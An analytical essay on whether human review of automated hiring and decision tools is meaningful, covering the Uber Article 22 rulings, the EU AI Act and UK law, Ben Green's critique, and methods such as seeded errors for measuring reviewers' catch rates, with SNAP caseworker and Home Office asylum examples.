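- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, had spoken to a suspended driver before making a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

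An interview is sensible evidence of human review because it is easy to prove and gives the driver a chance to correct a mistake. But it doesn't show that the driver's answers could have changed the outcome, since a company could phone every driver, read out a script and close the account anyway. The judges would have learned more from figures on how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged.

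An employer would find it hard to copy what worked for Uber. It can't interview everyone the tool ranks low, since avoiding those interviews is why it has the tool. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as who reviewed the applications, what they looked at and which recommendations they changed.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

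### Real review can mean less explanation

The three successful drivers also won the right to an explanation. Uber had to tell them which factors had counted in the decision and roughly how much weight each had, and it could not withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day (EU agency Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent the drivers only more information about its human review.

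The fourth driver did not win this right, because the Court of Appeal held that people can demand the logic of a decision only if it was solely automated. The interview made the human review count as real, so it also ended the driver's claim to an explanation. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated.

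On the Dutch reading, this provision gives a rejected applicant no right to learn how the tool scored her if a recruiter considered her file. She may need that information as much as anyone, because the recruiter may have seen the score before considering it.

A 2026 collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, has since widened the dispute over Uber's software. In it, a foundation cites Article 22 and alleges that drivers don't know how Uber's systems use their data to set pay and allocate rides. No court has ruled on these allegations.

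### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly matters when human involvement is missing or fake. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment. An employer using one therefore has oversight duties under the Act even when a recruiter makes the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which in hiring is usually the vendor, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the employer, to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,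 training and authority, and give them the support they need.

A recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the tool would clearly fall short of this. A recruiter with authority but only a few seconds per application is a harder case, because neither article sets a minimum time. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also criticises the Act for lacking rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

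The duty concerning automation bias may have little effect on its own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been warned that a recommender discriminated were no less likely to follow it than those given a fair one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a decision may still count as automated under Article 22 even if the vendor and employer meet these duties and the overseer knows about the bias. The Act regulates how they set up the oversight, while the test in SCHUFA is how much the score determines the result. The paper adds that it is almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a human really made a decision. In the Uber case, the judges eased this problem for the drivers by holding the lack of evidence against the company.

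None of these oversight duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from December 2, 2027 to the category of high-risk AI that includes employment, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

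One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect in July.

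### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test looks stricter than a literal reading of "solely", because a reviewer who clicks through a list would not count. It is close to what the European guidelines already said, though a British minister can now define which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

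The Act also changed the rules for employers whose human review isn't meaningful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that solely automated decisions are now allowed by default, unless they rely even partly on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The employer must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. A British employer could therefore let software alone reject applicants if it offered these safeguards.

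That might make fake review less tempting, because an employer no longer needs a reviewer to make most automated rejections lawful. But the employer can still avoid the safeguards by claiming a person was meaningfully involved. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* say the new framework is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. The right to information about the logic of a decision also depends on whether the decision was solely automated, as it did for the Uber drivers. How much the change protects applicants will depend largely on how the minister and the courts interpret "meaningful".

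### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume that a person with enough authority and information can supervise the software. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, the American researcher Ben Green argued that this assumption is wrong, and that rules based on it can do harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out much of the argument, which has five steps:

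1. Lawmakers respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human involvement. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they limited solely automated decisions or emphasised human discretion.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise a bad output and correct it.
3. Overseers can't do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs and overrule correct ones, and attempts to help them, such as training or showing how confident the system is, have had inconsistent results.
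4. A flawed system therefore remains flawed after someone adds an overseer, but the overseer makes it look safe.
5. So the rules help to legitimise systems that organisations should perhaps not be using at all.

The third step can be tested most directly, and the evidence on it is mixed. People in the University of Washington experiment copied severe racial bias, but recruiters at Jobindex contacted a more balanced group than the software would have chosen. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which human operators caught a system's errors.

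One design has improved the combined accuracy of a person and a system on some tasks. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This design suits tasks where someone can later establish the right answer, which is rarely possible for an applicant who wasn't hired.

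Green's claim is therefore too strong if it means that people can never oversee software well. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that lawmakers rely on oversight without knowing whether it works in the relevant setting. This weaker claim holds for both the GDPR and the AI Act as they apply to hiring.

The fourth step depends on what would happen without the rule. If an employer would use the same tool with no reviewer, even weak review might help a few applicants and would rarely make things worse. If the tool would be unlawful or unacceptable to the public without a reviewer, one who changes nothing does real harm by allowing the employer to use it. Green's objection is therefore stronger in the EU than in most of the United States, because a person's involvement can decide whether Article 22 applies in the EU, while most US employers generally don't need a reviewer to use a screening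 tool.

### Dignity, unusual cases and responsibility

Human review can have value even if it doesn't reduce errors. Someone about to lose her income may feel she deserves a hearing from a person who can understand her and respond. Corrêa and colleagues note that scholars often connect oversight with autonomy, and they defend oversight partly as a way to keep empathy in decisions.

This is a good argument for contact between the reviewer and the person affected. It gives little support to review by someone in another country who approves a rejection without speaking to anyone, as Uber's staff apparently did with three of the drivers. Also, not everyone finds it demeaning to talk to a machine. Most applicants at PSG chose the AI interviewer when they had a choice, although a person still made the decision.

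Reviewers may also notice facts that a system can't detect. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or cares for siblings, and then changes how she assesses the student. A recruiter might likewise discover that a gap in a résumé was due to illness.

But the teacher helps because she learns something new by asking the student. A recruiter who has only the résumé and the score is unlikely to learn why the gap is there. Even managers who could meet applicants made worse hires on average when they overruled a hiring test, though some of their exceptions may have been right. Unusual cases are therefore a stronger argument for a right to add information and appeal than for routine approval of every recommendation.

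The third defence, from Corrêa and colleagues, is that assigning oversight to people makes it easier to hold someone liable, because software can't compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty. In their medical example, a trained doctor reviews an AI's diagnosis and is responsible for the result.

Whether this is fair depends on the position of the person who signs. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight:

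- The overseer has the power to change the system or its effects.
- She knows enough about the situation to see a risk and how to avert it.
- She has control over her own actions, including her attention.
- She wants to reduce the risk.

In their view, the first three are enough to make her morally responsible. A recruiter with three hundred recommendations to confirm by noon may have the power to reject any of them but lack the knowledge or attention to tell which are wrong. Blaming her for a biased shortlist would protect the employer that set the deadline and the vendor that built the tool. The law can also hold those organisations liable without requiring anyone to sign off.

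The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Some of the professionals interviewed after the European experiment would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it suited their employer's strategy, and more time and training would not have made them good overseers.

Green proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions, and requiring evidence that people can provide it before anyone relies on them to do so. Under Article 22, however, Uber had to produce evidence only after its drivers sued. The appeal court found that evidence inadequate more than two years after the last of those drivers lost their account.

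## How to test whether human review works

Uber told the Dutch courts how its reviewers were supposed to work, but gave no figures on how often those reviewers had changed an outcome. An employer could collect such figures before anyone sues. It needs to know how often its reviewers correct the tool's mistakes and how often they overrule the tool when it is right.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a screening tool is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. A reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors and wrongly reverses a share $f$ of the correct outputs. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

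$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers the errors she adds. Review therefore helps only if she corrects more errors than she adds, which means $ec > (1-e)f$.

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applications and is wrong about 100 of them ($e = 0.10$). The reviewer catches 20 of the 100 errors ($c = 0.20$) and reverses 27 of the 900 correct outputs ($f = 0.03$). That leaves 80 of the original errors and adds 27 new ones, so the error rate rises from 10 percent to 10.7 percent. Because the tool is right nine times as often as it is wrong, even a small $f$ can add more errors than the reviewer removes.

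Rearranging the condition shows how bad a tool must be before this reviewer improves it:

$$e > \frac{f}{c+f} = \frac{0.03}{0.23} \approx 0.13$$

The same reviewer would reduce errors with a tool that is wrong 20 percent of the time but slightly increase them with one that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the tool is wrong only 2 percent of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error adds more errors than she removes when she reverses more than about 2 percent of the correct outputs.

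In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) points out that both kinds of mistake happen in practice. He cites research on US judges who often overruled an algorithm's recommendations. Had they followed them, they would have jailed considerably fewer people with no loss to public safety.

The formula counts all errors equally, but rejecting a good applicant and interviewing a weak one have different consequences. An employer should therefore calculate $c$ and $f$ separately for rejections and recommendations, and for each group of applicants. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10 percent of the qualified applicants in each of two groups. If reviewers reverse 40 percent of these rejections in one group and 10 percent in the other, the final rates of wrongful rejection are 6 and 9 percent. Review has reduced errors in both groups but created a gap between them.

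### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. The UK's ICO has long treated routine agreement as a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

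The reviewer in the example overruled the tool 47 times in 1,000, a rate of 4.7 percent. Very different reviewers could have the same rate:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Override rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right to overrule | 47 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| The example | 20 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| Always wrong to overrule | 0 of 100 | 47 of 900 | 4.7% | 14.7% |

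An employer that sets a target for overrides can make matters worse, because reviewers can meet it by reversing decisions at random.

In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. The reasons help an auditor tell good overrides from bad ones. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overruling a system may decide not to overrule it. Asking instead for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the system, would remove this incentive to agree.

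### Seeded errors

To measure $c$ directly, an employer can slip cases with a known wrong output into reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. An insurer might invent one applicant who lacks a required licence and label her a strong match, and another who meets every requirement and label him a weak match. The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

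If reviewers catch 20 of 100 seeded errors, the 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

The true catch rate is then probably between 12 and 28 percent. This range is narrow enough to show that reviewers miss most errors, but not whether they do more harm than good, which also depends on $f$. In the example, review adds only 0.7 percentage points of error, and distinguishing that from zero would take roughly 400 seeded errors and 4,000 correct outputs.

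The result also depends on which errors the employer plants. A missing licence is easier to spot than a work history the model has misread, so the best errors to plant are ones the tool has actually made. They should also be rare, because a test full of errors would make reviewers more alert than usual. Invented applicants must not take real places on a shortlist, and if the employer alters a real applicant's score, it must restore the original before anyone uses the score to make a decision.

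Employers can also use seeded errors to train reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who practise on a system's mistakes get better at spotting them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. The employer would need different cases for the test.

### Decisions made without the advice

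Auditors can test whether a tool's advice leads reviewers into errors by having them record a decision before they see the output and then letting them revise it. If a recruiter first marks an applicant as qualified and then rejects him after seeing a low score, the record shows that the decision changed after the recruiter saw the score. A catch rate alone does not distinguish errors caused by the tool's advice from mistakes reviewers would have made without it.

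Deciding before seeing the score also guards against anchoring, so recruiters who do this may be more independent than those who see it straight away. An employer therefore cannot assume that the result from this test holds for its usual review procedure.

The employer can avoid this problem by hiding the advice for a random share of applications. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 applicants "low", and the software hides the label for a random 500. Recruiters advance 45 of those 500 (9 percent) but only 10 of the 500 whose label they can see (2 percent). Because the software chose at random, the label caused the difference of 7 points, give or take about 3. The software must also shuffle the list, or recruiters could guess the hidden label from an applicant's position.

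This test would show whether people would have decided differently without the score, which the SCHUFA ruling and *Mobley* leave open. It can be run without knowing which applicants were qualified, but without that information it can't show whether the label made the decisions better or worse.

### Three minutes for each of 2,404 applicants

The easiest way to test a claim that a person reviews every application is to compare the hours required with the hours available. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications. At three minutes each, one recruiter would need about 120 hours, or three working weeks, to read them. If she had one eight-hour day, she could spend about 12 seconds on each.

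Software could reduce the load by picking out the cases that most need a human. Sterz and colleagues imagine a tool that sets aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair. If it left a fifth of the applications for the reviewer, reading them would take 24 hours. But she can't catch errors in the four-fifths she doesn't read. If half of the errors are in the part she reads and she catches 40 percent of those, $c$ is still only 0.20.

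A second review of a random sample takes less work, and rejections are the best place to start. The ICO notes that a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's profile and answers, but reject another candidate in the same process with a click because of a low score.

Suppose the employer advances 104 of the 2,404 applicants and rejects 2,300. A second reviewer spends ten hours reading 200 of the rejected applications without seeing the score or the first decision. She would have advanced ten of them, or 5 percent. With a margin of error of 3 percentage points, this suggests she would have advanced between about 45 and 185 of all 2,300 rejected applicants.

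### When nobody knows the right answer

The second reviewer may be wrong. If she mistakenly favours 5 percent of correctly rejected applicants, she will object to about ten of the 200 rejections even if all of them were correct. A third reader could settle the disputed cases, but all three may share a prejudice.

Hiring records don't settle whether human review works either, because, as Zhao and Wei point out, they mix up exposure, preference and qualification. An applicant without a callback may have been unqualified, or the recruiter may have disliked her résumé or never opened it. They also caution against treating agreement between humans as the truth. Job performance would be better evidence, but an employer observes it only for the people it hires, unless it lets some low scorers through at random.

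An employer can still test the parts of a decision that have a checkable answer, such as whether a résumé lists a licence or whether a summary matches the interview transcript. Seeded errors work well here because whoever writes the test case also sets the correct answer. For judgements such as whether someone has leadership potential, an employer can measure the tool's influence by withholding its advice, but $c$ and $f$ will depend on whose opinion counts as correct. Reporting one catch rate for both kinds of judgement would therefore overstate what the employer knows.

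### Why reviewers miss errors

A low catch rate does not reveal its own cause. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight suggest where to look:

| Condition | How it might fail in hiring | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | The software has already sent the rejection | Whether an override reaches the applicant |
| Knowledge of the situation | The recruiter sees a score but not the application | Whether she catches more errors with the full file |
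| Control over her own actions and attention | She has hundreds of files to finish by noon | Whether she catches more with fewer files |
| Intention to reduce the risk | Her manager rewards speed | Whether she catches errors in training but passes them at work |

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. They also describe a conflict of roles common in hiring, where the same HR manager may have to both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she has a reason to leave the tool's list unchanged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that where managers measure throughput, overriding the tool should not hurt a reviewer's career.

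A reviewer who sees one application at a time may also be unable to recognise patterns across applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hiring system in which speech recognition makes more errors for some applicants, and divides oversight into three layers. The person handling a case can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. A second layer monitors the whole system and can switch the evaluation off. A third checks compliance and can propose fixes for unfairness. Seeded errors test the first layer, but testing the other two requires data on many applicants.

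Feedback may raise the catch rate. Walter describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions helped with both. He expects feedback to work best when the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same, which will be hard if the employer's language model changes every few months.

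### Requiring a test before deployment

Walter wanted the EU to require tests of human oversight for high-risk AI. The simplest test would compare the outcomes of human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials as part of the checks a system must pass before it goes on sale. The AI Act's article on oversight, as adopted, does not require such a trial.

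The two proposals differ on what should follow a failed test. Walter's brief proposes limiting or prohibiting human oversight where it does not prevent harm. The magazine article proposes not using the system in its current form if it is biased and people can't correct the bias. Choosing between these remedies requires a third figure, the error rate of people working without the tool. If the tool alone is wrong 10 percent of the time, the tool with a reviewer 10.7 percent, and the reviewer alone 20 percent, dropping the tool would nearly double the errors. Dropping the reviewer would produce the fewest errors, but in Europe it could also make the decision solely automated and therefore restricted.

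A vendor can test whether its design helps people notice errors, but it doesn't know who will use the tool or how many applications they will have to review. The employer would have to repeat the test with its own recruiters at their normal pace, and again after a major update. Whoever chooses the seeded errors can make the review look more effective than it is by choosing obvious ones, so an outside auditor should choose them.

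### Wrong advice for benefits caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to this scheme. It studied caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. These caseworkers advise applicants, and government staff decide who is eligible.

The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions based on common errors in the programme, and had two experts confirm each answer. They gave 125 caseworkers 45 questions each. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw no advice, and the other 94 saw a language model's suggestion with every question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45, using plausible mistakes that models had made.

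For 35 questions, they could compare answers with a correct suggestion, a wrong one and none:

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The bottom row gives both quantities in the formula. Caseworkers replaced a wrong suggestion with the right answer 18.5 percent of the time ($c = 0.185$) and answered incorrectly despite a correct suggestion 27.1 percent of the time ($f = 0.271$). On questions like these, their review would improve a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot was wrong more than 59 percent of the time. The real chatbot that the study was based on got 15 percent of the multiple-choice questions wrong.

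A catch rate needs a baseline, which here comes from the group without advice. These questions were hard, and caseworkers in that group got most of them wrong. Wrong advice still halved accuracy. On the easy questions, it cut the share of right answers from a large majority to a minority, though that figure is less certain than the others because only four questions counted as easy.

The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with it about as often however accurate it was. Gosciak and colleagues are more concerned about the good advice that people ignored. When the chatbot was 96 to 100 percent accurate, caseworkers scored only 76 percent.

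Across all 45 questions, caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions still averaged 70 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who did not. A nonprofit could reasonably give its staff the chatbot for that reason, but it should not count on them to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

The researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other chatbots, so caseworkers who can look up the rules might catch more errors. More than a third of participants also failed an attention check, though the results were similar without them. The values of $c$ and $f$ therefore won't carry over to recruiters, but employers can use the same method wherever they can write cases with a definite answer, such as whether an applicant meets the stated requirements.

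### Asylum summaries with no catch rate

The UK Home Office has introduced a language model into more serious decisions without such a test. Its tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide asylum claims. In the pilot, officials using it reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

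Specialists checked every summary in the pilot first and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the claimants, but officials never saw the summaries they would most need to catch. The evaluation found similar decision quality with and without the tool, but this is little evidence of how officials handle a bad summary. To look for over-reliance, the evaluators interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People's accounts of how much they rely on AI may not match what they do, as the European hiring experiment showed.

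The tool went into general use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, claimants are not told that AI summarises their case, so they have little chance to correct the summary.

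Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22 percent failed the first assessment. They examined 56 at a second stage, where 30 failed, as Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports. The campaigners object that 203 is only about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. The small sample is a minor problem, because 203 summaries chosen at random would estimate the failure rate to within about 6 percentage points. The bigger problems are that nobody outside the Home Office knows exactly what counted as a failure, and that these checks estimate only $e$, not how many of the bad summaries officials caught.

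The Home Office already has the material to test whether human review works. The summaries it removed from the pilot contain real mistakes by the tool, which experts have identified. Once those cases are closed, officials could decide them again as an exercise, some with the flawed summary and the transcript and others with the transcript alone. Comparing the two groups' decisions would show how often a bad summary changes a decision, without putting any claimant at risk.
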